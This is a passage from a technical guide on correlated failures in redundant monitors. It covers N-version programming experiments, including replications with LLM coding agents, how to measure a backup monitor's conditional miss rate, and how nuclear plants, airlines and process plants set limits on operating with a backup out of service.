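Two separately built monitors of one type are in the same position as the two programs. What can be done about it is to choose a second monitor that finds different hazards hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that different methods produce, and found that using different methods lowers the probability of simultaneous failure. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the difficulties of an input under each method, and μ₁ and μ₂ their averages,

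joint failure rate = μ₁μ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard under both methods, and negative when inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. Littlewood therefore concludes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that "forced" diversity, which requires different methods as well as separate teams, could in theory make joint failures rarer than they would be under independence.

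Suppose that one in ten overfills at the tank is slow, and that the primary monitor misses 10% of the slow ones and none of the others, so it misses 1% of all overfills. Each of the second monitors below also misses 1% of all overfills.

| Second monitor | Misses of slow overfills | Misses of other overfills | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as the primary | 10% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Equally good at both kinds | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
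| Better at slow overfills | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.001% |

The joint miss rate in the top row is a hundred times that in the bottom row, even if the two monitors share no wiring, power supply or technician in either case. To achieve the lower rate, the buyer has to know which hazards are hard for the primary monitor to detect.

### Experiments with separately written programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the theory's main claim, that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million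 more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Every shared fault the researchers examined involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one of them does not explain the excess.

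Their published counts can also be used to calculate c for particular pairs. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Suppose it is the primary, and someone is choosing a second program from four written at the University of California, Irvine.

| Second program | Failures in a million inputs | Failures on the 323 inputs that defeat program 8 | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
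| 20 | 936 | 323 | 100% |
| 25 | 97 | 94 | 29% |
| 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 11% |
| 24 | 260 | 0 | 0% |

Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27 programs, but it would be a better backup for program 8 than program 25, which failed a hundredth as often. Program 20 would add nothing as a backup for program 8. If program 20 were the primary and program 8 the backup, program 8 would fail on 35% of program 20's failures, so c also depends on which program is the primary.

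The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong on a computer with limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the possible orders of the points. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical methods, and thought none of the shared faults came from the specification. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. The experiment covered one task and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

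Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and correct programs largely by themselves. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of five such tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. They then ran the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

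Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They take this as strong evidence that the method is useful in practice.

Most of the fall came from outvoting one bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, 56% of all the single-program failures, and voting protects well against a lone failure. Voting helped much less with a fault that many programs shared, which caused failures on the same 419 inputs in all three languages. The published totals fit closely if 18 of the 48 programs had this fault. At least two of those 18 would then appear in 31% of the possible groups, giving an average of 130.96 failures per group, against the published 130.99. On that reading, voting removed nearly all of the unshared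 failures but only about a sixth of the shared ones, cutting them from 157 per program to 131 per group. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern for inputs on which more than a third of the programs fail.

The shared fault was again geometric. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which for an obtuse triangle is larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like the misunderstandings that Knight and Leveson described. Ron and colleagues did find a real ambiguity about how to measure an angle, but it accounted for few of the failures.

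In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve language models for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they simulated majority votes among the rest. The average reliability score rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what would be expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figures were 27% and 24%.

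No combination of models beat the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The strongest pair included it and scored 0.97. Ron and colleagues are more favourable to voting partly because they compared it with the average program. A buyer who could run their million tests in advance would use one of the 27 programs that never failed. Voting is more useful to someone who can't tell which programs are reliable.

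Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allows, than on ordinary ones. And different failures did not always mean different faults. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of relying on overall totals where the arrangement of the data mattered. The study left out the largest models of its time, so its percentages may not hold for newer ones. (Whether AI models also share errors when they work as monitors is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

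These voting results show that separate development leaves a large overlap in failures, and that the size of this overlap is hard to predict. This also applies to a one-of-two alarm, which needs only one monitor to notice the hazard, but the results don't measure the benefit of such an alarm.

### Measuring the conditional miss rate

The researchers could count joint failures because they had the right answers, which a site running two monitors usually lacks. Two programs that fail on the same input may at least give different wrong answers, and some systems exploit this. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnect if two programs disagree. But when two monitors both miss a hazard, both stay silent, just as they would if nothing were wrong. To count joint failures, the site therefore needs another way to find out when a hazard was present.

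1. Define the hazard and a miss before looking at any results. At the tank, an alarm that sounds too late for anyone to close the valve should count as a miss.
2. Find cases of the hazard by a method that relies on neither monitor, such as measuring the tank by hand after each delivery, or staging overfills with water or simulated signals.
3. Pick out the cases that the primary monitor missed. Call their number n.
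4. Expose the second monitor to each of these cases under the original conditions, without letting it, or the person running it, know what the primary reported. A recording will do if it contains everything that the second monitor would have sensed.
5. Count the cases that the second monitor also missed, k. The estimate of c is k/n, and the report should give an upper bound with it.
6. Find the cause of every joint miss, and repeat the measurement after a significant change to either monitor.

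The second step is the easiest to get wrong. If a site lists only the hazards that at least one monitor reported, the list contains no joint misses, so c is zero however often both monitors miss the same hazard.

Even when the procedure is sound, the true conditional miss rate could still be about 10% after 30 primary misses with no joint miss. If that rate is c, the probability of seeing no joint miss in n primary misses is (1 − c)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of c at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 30 the bound is 9.5%, and the approximation 3/n gives 10%. One joint miss in the 30 would raise the bound to 15%, and three would raise it to 24%.

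If the primary monitor misses 1% of hazards, it takes about 3,000 hazards to produce those 30 misses. If none of the 30 is a joint miss, they would support a claim that the pair misses no more than about 0.1% of hazards, which is ten times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying two 1% miss rates. This limit doesn't account for uncertainty about the primary's own miss rate. The table gives the effort needed for other claims under the same assumption.

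| Claim, at 95% confidence | Primary misses needed | Hazards needed at a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| c is below 50% | 5 | 500 |
| c is below 20% | 14 | 1,400 |
| c is below 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| c is below 1% | 299 | 29,900 |

No fuel depot will have 500 real overfills, let alone 3,000. A depot can instead stage overfills, replay recordings or pool records with sites that use the same pair of monitors. Recordings of past misses are especially useful, because a tester who has 30 of them can use those and skip the other 2,970 hazards.

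The bound holds only if the misses in the test resemble future ones. Thirty misses by one tired operator on one night are closer to a single observation than to 30. People tend to stage hazards they have already thought of, so if they also designed the monitors, the test will omit the hazards they overlooked in the design. The test should also include extreme cases, because Nogueira and colleagues found more overlap there. But if it overrepresents hard cases, its results need reweighting to match how often those cases occur.

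When there are too few misses to measure their overlap directly, a site can check whether both monitors tend to miss the same kinds of hazard. The site sorts its hazards into groups, such as slow and fast overfills or day and night deliveries, and calculates each monitor's miss rate in each group. This uses all of the second monitor's misses, including those on hazards that the primary caught. If both monitors do worse in the same groups, their misses probably overlap more than they would if the monitors were independent. If they don't, the misses may still overlap more than that, because each group may contain a mix of hard and easy cases.

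A ratio makes the size of the overlap easier to compare between pairs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes one for software that AI models write and check. It divides the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates that the two tend to fail together. The equivalent for monitors is c divided by the second monitor's overall miss rate. If an alarm misses 10% of all overfills but 50% of those the operator misses, the ratio is 5. Ghanem stresses that independence is a property of the pair, so a checker may be independent of one writer but not of another. A change in working practice can also remove independence, for example when a person starts reading the machine's verdict before forming a view.

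### Reducing the overlap

ONR's guidance supports most of the measures below. Each check tests whether the measure has removed the shared cause.

| Shared cause | Measure | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Power and other services | Separate supplies | Switch off each supply in turn and see which alarms still work |
| Sensor data | A separate sensor, preferably of a different physical quantity | Freeze one reading and confirm that the other channel still responds |
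| Environment | Distance or fire barriers | Walk the cable routes and mark every room that both channels enter |
| Design and parts | Different working principles and suppliers | Compare the parts lists, including sub-suppliers |
| Maintenance | Different crews, with staggered tests | Read the work records for names, dates and procedures |
| Specification | Separately written descriptions of the hazard | Compare them before building, then test on hazards that neither author chose |
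| Software or AI model | Different methods or models | Measure c on the primary's misses |

Separate specifications are worth having only if different people write them. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which a mathematical comparison of two independent specifications exposed errors before programming began. In another project, the researchers used three specifications, each in a different language, but one person had written them all, so a single misunderstanding could have entered every version.

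The upper rows of the table are easier to verify than the lower ones. A technician can show in an afternoon that two channels do not share a power supply, but no inspection can show that two designers, or two AI models, do not share a misunderstanding. In the experiments, programs written at different universities or in different languages still shared many failures. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the model helped most, changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt made little difference. Such differences give reason to hope for a low c, but a safety argument that depends on a low c needs a measurement of it.

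A site can start with the failures in the primary monitor's record. Tank 912's gauge stuck often, so its second monitor mainly needed to work when the gauge was stuck. A site can test this by freezing the gauge reading and raising the level at the switch, or simulating the rise, with the switch exactly as it was after the last maintenance visit. If the test lever had dropped to its inoperable position, the alarm would have stayed silent, and the site would have found that both monitors missed the rise without spilling any petrol.

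## Deciding whether a backup may be left out of service, and for how long

Every backup is out of service at some point, either because a crew is testing or repairing it or because it has broken and the spare part will take a week to arrive. Somebody then has to decide whether the plant, aircraft or depot can keep operating without it.

Whoever decides to leave a backup out of service should be able to state the ground for the decision. Four possible grounds leave the safety argument as strong as it was. The fifth is that somebody accepts the extra risk of weaker protection for a limited time. People often present this accepted risk as if protection were unchanged.

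### Grounds for carrying on

| Ground | What has to be true | Example at the petrol tank | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim rests on the component | The safety argument works without it | The supervisors' alarm clock has a flat battery | Someone starts to rely on the clock |
| What remains still meets the requirement | The other components can do the job, even after one further failure | One of three automatic cut-offs is away for repair, and any one of them can stop a delivery | Another cut-off fails |
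| The hazard is absent | Nothing can cause the hazard until the component is back | Fitters have bolted a steel plate across the inlet pipe | Someone removes the plate |
| An equally good substitute is in place | The substitute catches the same hazards, as quickly and as reliably | A tested spare switch, with its own power and cable, does the alarm's job | The substitute fails |
| Protection is weaker, but only briefly | Someone with authority has accepted the added risk and set a limit | Deliveries continue for a few days with only the operator and the gauge | The limit runs out |

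The alarm clock can stay broken indefinitely because the safety argument does not rely on it. But an uncredited component may have affected a number that the argument does rely on. If the depot measured the operator's 1% miss rate while an uncredited alarm was working, the alarm may have prompted some of the operator's catches, and switching it off could raise the miss rate.

While a component is out of service, the remaining equipment must still satisfy the single-failure criterion and achieve the claimed miss rate. In the earlier beta-factor example, going from three channels to two raised the joint miss rate only from 0.100% to 0.108%. A site with three such cut-offs and a claimed miss rate of 0.2% can therefore send one away for repair. It can't send a second, because a single failure would then leave the tank with no automatic cut-off.

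A hazard counts as absent only if a physical barrier, such as a plate across the tank's inlet pipe, keeps it away. An empty delivery schedule is not enough, because the pipeline operator could send petrol to the wrong tank. When the work is finished, the crew should refit and test the backup before anyone removes the plate.

A substitute for the backup has to catch what the primary monitor misses. A worker who stands in for the high-level alarm by reading the tank gauge adds almost no protection if that gauge freezes. Hourly measurements by hand will miss most overfills that develop in 20 minutes. Either arrangement may be worth having as a compensating measure, but deliveries would still be riskier than with the alarm working.

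Accepting weaker protection for a short time is often reasonable, because fewer hazards are likely to arise during a short outage. If one does arise, though, the tank is no better protected on the first day of the outage than on the hundredth. A short outage, a low chance of a delivery and a substitute that is nearly as good are all reasons to think the added risk is small, but somebody still has to accept that risk.

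### Bypassing a channel or setting it to alarm

When one channel of a voting group fails, the crew can often either bypass it, so that it never votes for an alarm, or trip it, so that it always does.

The table takes the earlier two-of-three group, with independent channels and 1% rates for both kinds of error.

| State of the third channel | What the alarm now needs | Misses | False alarms | If another channel dies silently |
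|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | The other two can still raise the alarm together |
| Bypassed | Two of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | No alarm is possible |
| Set to alarm | One of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | The last channel can still raise the alarm alone |

Bypassing the failed channel makes the group miss about 67 times as many hazards, because both remaining channels now have to detect the hazard. Setting the failed channel to alarm supplies one of the two required votes, so either working channel can supply the other. The group then misses fewer hazards than it did when all three channels worked.

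The choice also changes the ground for carrying on. A group with one channel set to alarm can lose another and still detect an overfill, so what remains may meet the requirement. A group with one channel bypassed cannot, so someone is accepting weaker protection. (A channel that dies silently leaves the group in the bypassed state without anyone having decided it.)

Shared causes of failure reduce the difference between these options. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that makes all three miss, the group misses 0.12% of hazards in normal use, 1.9% with one channel bypassed and 0.11% with one set to alarm. Bypassing a channel is still much worse than normal use, but setting it to alarm is only slightly better.

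Setting the channel to alarm would cause about 20 false stops in 1,000 deliveries, compared with 0.1 under bypass. Suppose, as before, that 1 delivery in 1,000 is heading for an overfill and the operator misses 1% of those. Setting the channel to alarm then causes about 100,000 extra false stops for each overfill it prevents, or about 1,000 at a tank with no operator. If 1 false stop in 10,000 bursts the pipeline, with consequences as bad as an overfill, setting the channel to alarm is safer at the tank with no operator, but bypassing it is safer where an operator is watching. Stopping deliveries to the tank until the repair is finished avoids both overfills and false stops.

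A crew should also find out how its own voting system responds to a bypass. Some systems then require only one of the remaining two channels to report, while others still require two. Bypass switches with the same label can therefore reduce misses at one site and increase them at another.

### Calculating an outage limit

When protection is weaker for a time, the added risk of one outage is

added risk = (accident frequency with the component out − accident frequency with it in) × length of the outage

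At the tank, the hazard comes with deliveries, so it makes sense to count deliveries instead of days. Without the alarm, the site loses only the catches that the alarm would have made among the operator's misses, so the added risk per delivery is

share of deliveries heading for an overfill × operator's miss rate × (1 − c)

where c is the alarm's conditional miss rate. With the figures above and a c of 10%, this is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9, or 9 in a million. If the site will accept an added risk of no more than 1 in 10,000 per outage, it can take 11 deliveries before the alarm must be back. If c is 50%, it can take 20.

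The worse alarm gets the longer limit, because the site loses less by doing without it. To be cautious, a site should therefore assume that c is high when it claims credit for a second monitor, and low when it decides how long that monitor may be left out. Taking c as zero gives a limit of 10 deliveries, close enough to 11 that a depot could reasonably use it without measuring c.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a judgement about how much risk is worth accepting to keep the depot open, not a result of the calculation. The time limit should not depend on how long a repair takes. If the spare part takes three weeks to arrive and the limit is three days, the site should stop deliveries or find a real substitute.

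### Outage limits at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have the most explicit rules. Each plant's operating licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working while the plant runs. They also set an outage limit, called a completion time, for many possible shortfalls.

1. The operators find that one of two redundant subsystems cannot do its job, and the clock starts.
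2. They have seven days to restore it.
3. If they fail, they must bring the reactor to a first stage of shutdown within 6 hours and a deeper one within 36.
4. If the other subsystem fails as well, the safety function is lost. The seven days no longer apply, and the operators must follow the separate actions laid down for that condition, which may mean shutting down.

During the seven days, the plant may be unable to survive one further failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving changes to these limits, acknowledges that single-failure requirements are "typically suspended" while a subsystem is out of service. Setting such an outage limit means accepting risk, and the limit is not evidence that the remaining subsystem is enough.

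The original limits came from operating experience and engineering judgement, with some insight from risk studies. Since the mid-1980s the regulator has also considered probabilistic risk assessment, which uses a model of the plant to estimate how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.177, explains how a plant can use such a model to support a longer limit and sets out five principles for a proposed change.

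- The change meets current regulations, unless the plant is asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the regulator's safety goals.
- The plant monitors the effect afterwards.

Only the fourth principle concerns the size of a calculated risk. Its main measure has a long name, incremental conditional core damage probability, but the arithmetic is the same as for the tank:

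added probability of core damage = (core-damage frequency with the equipment out − baseline frequency) × length of one outage

Suppose that taking a backup out of service raises the core-damage frequency from 1 to 5 in 100,000 per year. The increase is 4 in 100,000 per year, so an outage of d days adds 0.00004 × d/365 to the probability of core damage. The added probability reaches one in a million after 9.1 days. The NRC prefers standard limits such as 72 hours, 7 days and 14 days, so a plant in this case would normally ask for 7 days.

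The guide sets a second limit for a large early release of radioactive material, which could reach people before an evacuation takes effect.

| Change to the outage limit | Added probability of core damage per outage | Added probability of a large early release per outage |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 |
| One occasion only | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 |
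| One occasion only, with effective compensating measures | Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

These figures come from Revision 1 (2011). The agency issued Revision 2 in January 2021. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), the notice announcing it, describes updated guidance on defence in depth, new terminology and a clearer distinction between temporary and permanent extensions, but mentions no change to the numerical limits. A plant preparing an application should still take its figures from Revision 2 itself.

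Shutting down a reactor has its own risks, because the fuel keeps producing heat and the equipment out of service may be part of the system that removes it. The NRC therefore lets a plant compare the risk of continuing to run with the risk of shutting down. If both are unacceptably large, it expects the plant to look for ways to reduce them rather than simply extend the time limit. The same comparison is useful for aircraft, which can't stop in flight, and for chemical processes, where shutting down can create hazards that steady running does not.

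### Limits that change with the plant

A fixed limit is based on the assumption that the rest of the plant is in roughly its usual condition. A risk-informed completion time is instead calculated from the equipment actually out of service. In the NRC example, a plant with a seven-day limit can use this calculation to continue past that limit, but never past 30 days. The plant can't use the method to extend the limit once a safety function is lost.

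The method allows each extended outage to add up to 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage, ten times the usual limit for a permanent change. When the added probability exceeds, or seems likely to exceed, 1 in 1,000,000, the plant must take measures to manage the risk.

In the example where the frequency rises from 1 to 5 in 100,000 per year, the full allowance would last 91 days, so the 30-day cap applies. The plant must have risk-management measures in place by about the ninth day. After ten days, it has used 1.1 in a million of the 10 in a million allowed. If another component fails then and raises the frequency to 40 in 100,000 per year, the remaining 8.9 in a million will last only 8.3 more days, so the limit falls from day 30 to about day 18.

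The operators have at most 12 hours to recalculate after an unexpected failure like this, and less if the fixed limit is shorter. For planned work, they must recalculate before they start. If the new limit has already passed, they must begin the shutdown. They may not voluntarily enter, however briefly, any state in which the core-damage frequency would exceed 1 in 1,000 per year.

By the NRC's count, operators had applied to use the method for 71 reactor units, and the agency had approved 62 and was reviewing the other nine. The NRC suspended its approval of an earlier version of the method in November 2016 because of concerns that arose while staff reviewed individual plants' requests, and the industry submitted a revised version in 2018. NRC documents refer to a later set of revisions, so the conditions in a particular plant's licence may differ from those described here.

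Calculated limits have the advantage of accounting for what else is broken, while a fixed seven-day limit is the same whether everything else works or three other components are broken. But calculated limits make operators depend much more heavily on the model. An error in the model can affect every outage, whereas with a fixed limit it may have affected only one decision years ago.

### Why the calculated risk is not enough

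The NRC tells plants not to base a request on risk calculations alone, mainly because a model includes only the failures its builders thought of. Redundancy and defence in depth also protect against unknown causes of failure, and removing a backup reduces that protection without changing the calculated risk. The NRC therefore treats defence in depth as a separate principle in its guide, not as another input to the calculation.

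Even when the shared causes of failure are known, the calculation can also go wrong if it treats a failed channel like one removed for maintenance. Suppose two channels each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of the failures are shared, as in the beta-factor example. The chance that the second channel is dead is still about 1% if a crew takes a healthy first channel out for planned maintenance, but about 11% if the crew finds the first channel dead. Where the added risk is proportional to that chance, a nine-day limit for planned work would shrink to less than a day after a failure, until someone had checked the second channel.

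The NRC expects plants to consider why a component is out of service. A plant may reach the ordinary time limit before it has finished checking for a shared fault. Under the NRC's rules for risk-informed completion times, it can then either include the higher chance of common-cause failure in its calculation or take extra measures to support the equipment that still performs the function and, where practicable, reduce the chance that it will be needed.

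Errors in the frequencies matter too. The NRC argues that results for outage limits are less sensitive to such errors than results for design changes, because the same errors affect the figures with and without the component. Subtracting one figure from the other removes an error that adds the same amount to both, but not one that multiplies both. If every frequency in the example were three times too low, the plant would reach one in a million after three days instead of nine.

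Several other conditions in the guide are easy to leave out of a model, including whether a plant would voluntarily remove equipment when bad weather is forecast, and whether doing maintenance with the reactor running would involve different staff and so introduce new mistakes. The guide also warns against relying too much on procedures and extra vigilance to make up for missing equipment. A calculation that assumes people always carry out these measures can make them look very effective.

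The guide's numerical limits are approximate for the same reasons. An outage that adds 0.9 in a million to the calculated risk is not meaningfully safer than one that adds 1.1, and a plant close to the limit needs a stronger argument on the other four principles. Calculated risk may soon carry more weight elsewhere in American nuclear regulation. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that follows a presidential order of May 2025, would let plants use quantitative results to show that a change to the facility increases risk no more than minimally.

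### Aircraft and the minimum equipment list

Airlines face the same decision many times a day and make it using a minimum equipment list, which states what may be broken when an aircraft departs. The regulator approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own, which may be stricter but not more lenient. If equipment needed for safe flight does not appear on the list, it must work.

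For a broken item that is on the list, the procedure has four steps.

1. The crew or a mechanic records the fault.
2. They look up how many of the item the aircraft has, how many it needs for departure and what conditions apply.
3. Mechanics carry out any maintenance the list requires, such as securing the broken item so that it can't do harm, and the crew adopts any special operating procedure.
4. The aircraft may fly until the repair interval ends. If the item is still broken then, it stays on the ground unless the rules allow an extension.

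The repair interval depends on the item's category. The day on which someone records the fault does not count.

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | As stated for the particular item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

Several of the five grounds appear in these lists. The rule on weather radar, for example, relies on the hazard being absent. American rules allow an airliner to depart without working radar, but if forecasts or reports suggest thunderstorms along the route that the radar could detect, it may not depart at night or on an instrument flight. This condition is weaker than the steel plate across the tank's inlet because forecasts can be wrong, so some risk is still accepted.

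Category D covers optional or surplus equipment, which is close to the case in which no claim depends on the component. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's policy, another consideration is whether crews routinely rely on the item and whether their training and habits depend on it. Applying the same test to the depot's uncredited alarm would mean checking whether the operator had come to wait for it.

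The fixed intervals are simple enough for a mechanic to apply at the gate, but they measure exposure only crudely. In ten days a short-haul aircraft might make 60 flights and a long-haul aircraft 15. If the hazard arises mainly during take-off and landing, the short-haul aircraft runs four times the added risk under the same limit. Category A limits can be set in flights instead of days to account for this.

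### Bypass rules in the process industries

Chemical plants, refineries and many fuel depots use IEC 61511, an international standard for instrumented safety systems, which detect a dangerous condition and bring the process to a safe state. The standard has no equivalent of the airlines' repair limits of 3, 10 and 120 days, so each site has to justify its own bypasses and repair times.

1. Before the system enters service, the designers specify how staff may bypass it and what procedures apply while it is bypassed.
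2. A hazard analysis establishes which compensating measures would reduce the risk enough for the process to continue.
3. When someone needs a bypass, an authorised person approves it and staff record it. The control room must be able to see that it is in force.
4. The site repairs the fault within the maximum time that it assumed when it calculated the system's reliability.
5. If the site can't maintain safe operation with the compensating measures, it brings the process to a safe state.

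Under the standard, the process may continue only with a substitute that is nearly as good as the backup. How close it must be depends on the level of protection defined as sufficient in the hazard analysis. A site that replaces an automatic shutdown with a person watching a screen should compare their miss rates, since the person may be several times more likely to miss the hazard.

The standard also grades each safety function by its average probability of failing when needed, which gives a second way to limit bypasses. A bypassed function fails every time it is needed, so time in bypass raises that average. If a function may fail on no more than 1% of demands and unrevealed failures already account for 0.6%, it can be bypassed for the remaining 0.4% of the year, or about 35 hours. A site that expects to bypass it for longer needs a substitute good enough to count in the calculation, a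 more reliable function, or a weaker claim about the function's reliability.

An average has a weakness, because it gives the same weight to 35 hours in bypass whether they fall during a difficult start-up or steady running. Where a hazard arises mainly during certain operations, as overfills do during deliveries, the site should count bypass hours during those operations separately.

### Repeated and simultaneous outages

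A limit on a single outage does not restrict the number of outages. In the nuclear example, each seven-day outage adds 0.77 in a million to the probability of core damage, so each is within the limit of one in a million. Thirteen of them in a year add 1 in 100,000, which doubles the baseline risk. The NRC notes that technical specifications do not usually restrict how often such outages may occur, so it also evaluates permanent changes by their effect on yearly risk. Plants that use risk-informed completion times must periodically add up the risk of all their extensions. The NRC requires the yearly total to stay below 1 in 100,000, so even a plant that obeyed every limit could nearly double the example's baseline risk.

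Simultaneous outages can be far more dangerous than single ones, because the remaining equipment may depend on both missing components. Suppose that removing either of two components raises the core-damage frequency from 1 to 5 in 100,000 per year, but removing both raises it to 100 in 100,000. Either component can be out alone for about nine days before the added risk reaches one in a million. With both out, the added risk reaches that level in about nine hours.

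Yearly averages obscure how high the risk is while both components are out. If each component is out for one week a year, at random times, the outages overlap for an average of 3.2 hours a year. That adds only about 4% to the baseline risk, but during an overlap the risk is 100 times its normal level. If longer limits doubled both outages to two weeks, the average overlap would quadruple to about 13 hours a year.

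The NRC deals with combinations of outages in three tiers. In the first, the plant calculates the risk of the proposed outage alone. In the second, it identifies other equipment that would be especially dangerous to lose at the same time and sets restrictions to prevent those combinations. In the third, it runs a continuing programme to assess the combinations that actually arise, including the effects of tests and weather. The NRC's guide also requires the time limit for having several redundant subsystems out of service to be no longer than the limit for one of them.

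The problem is handled less formally in aircraft lists. Each item has its own interval, and the standard introduction to American master lists makes the airline responsible for considering how several broken items affect one another and the crew's workload. A chemical site can do something similar by checking every new bypass request against the bypasses already in force. With 20 components there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody is likely to have written a rule for every combination.

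## Operating safely while a backup is out of service

Suppose the tank's high-level alarm needs a new switch, the work will take two days, and someone with authority has decided that the depot may keep receiving petrol in the meantime. The procedure for operating safely during those two days has seven steps, and the first six come before anyone disconnects the switch.

| Step | What it prevents | How its omission shows |
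|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorise the outage | A repair crew accepting a risk for people who know nothing about it | The work record names who did the job but not who allowed it |
| 2. Confirm that the remaining channels work | Discovering during an overfill that the gauge was stuck as well | The last test of the gauge is months old |
| 3. Tell everyone who relies on the component | People waiting for an alarm that can't sound | Somebody on shift thinks the alarm is working |
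| 4. Put compensating measures in place | Running with less protection than the decision assumed | Nobody on site can name the person doing the substitute's job |
| 5. Protect the remaining channels from other work | A second crew disabling what is left | Another job on the same tank or power supply has the same dates |
| 6. Set an end time | A temporary outage becoming normal | The log entry has a start but no end, or a series of extensions |
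| 7. Restore and test | Putting back a switch that doesn't work | The log marks the repair complete but has no test result |

If the alarm fails without warning, the steps are the same, but the depot should stop deliveries while it works through them.

Whoever authorises the outage should know what the component does, be free to refuse, and not be under pressure to finish the job. The authorisation should list both the equipment being taken out of service and the functions that will stop working. For example, an operator may not know that "Isolate circuit 14" will disable the high-level alarms on two tanks.

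Staff have to test the remaining channel to confirm that it works, because a stuck gauge looks normal. At the tank, somebody can measure the level by hand and compare it with the screen. Testing just before the outage also makes an unrevealed failure much less likely. A channel like the earlier switch, tested once a year, is dead 1% of the time, but its average chance of being dead over the two days after a test is only about 0.005%.

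The operator on duty, the next shift and the pipeline company that sends the petrol all need to know that the backup is out of service. A cover over the alarm panel alerts anyone who missed the briefing. Protecting the remaining channels means postponing work on the gauge, its power supply and its computer, and on anything the compensating measure needs, such as a radio.

An end time should come with an action, such as stopping deliveries, and the name of the person who will take it. These are easier to agree on beforehand than on the last afternoon, when the new switch is nearly ready and a delivery is due.

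When the switch is back, the crew should test the whole channel in exactly the condition they intend to leave it. The padlock missing from Tank 912's switch shows why. The substitute should stay in place until the test succeeds, and the crew should then tell everyone they told about the outage. The depot should also record how long the alarm was actually out of service. The NRC expects a nuclear plant that changes an outage limit to check afterwards that the equipment's actual reliability and availability still match the analysis behind the change.

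### What makes a compensating measure adequate

A fire watch is a person who patrols a building while its fire alarm is out of service. This substitute works very differently from the equipment it replaces. A detector senses the air in one place all the time, while a patrol covers many places but is absent from each of them most of the time.

Let w be the time during which a fire is noticeable but still early enough for a warning to help, and let T be the time between visits to the same spot. If a fire is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that a visit falls within that period is w/T, provided T is at least w. In the table, w is 10 minutes.

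| Time between visits | Fires that a visit could catch in time | Fires caught if the watcher overlooks 1 in 10 on each visit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 17% | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 33% | 30% |
| 15 minutes | 67% | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 99% |

(At 5 minutes the watcher gets two chances, and the last figure assumes that overlooking the fire once doesn't make overlooking it again more likely.)

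If the alarm would have caught 95% of these fires in time, only the five-minute patrol matches it. An hourly patrol misses 85% of them, 17 times as many as the alarm.

The right interval between patrols depends on how fast the hazard develops. Waste smouldering in an office bin may allow an hour. Petrol spraying onto a hot pump allows only seconds, so no patrol is adequate there, and the site should shut the pump down instead.

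The watcher also needs a way to raise the alarm. If the outage has silenced the building's bells, the site has to provide and test another way to wake the people upstairs. A fire alarm may also close doors and stop the ventilation, and somebody has to take over those tasks too.

The watch matters most when the primary monitor is weakest. Hotel guests who are awake will often notice smoke themselves, so a patrol that runs only during the day misses the hours when guests are asleep and need it most.

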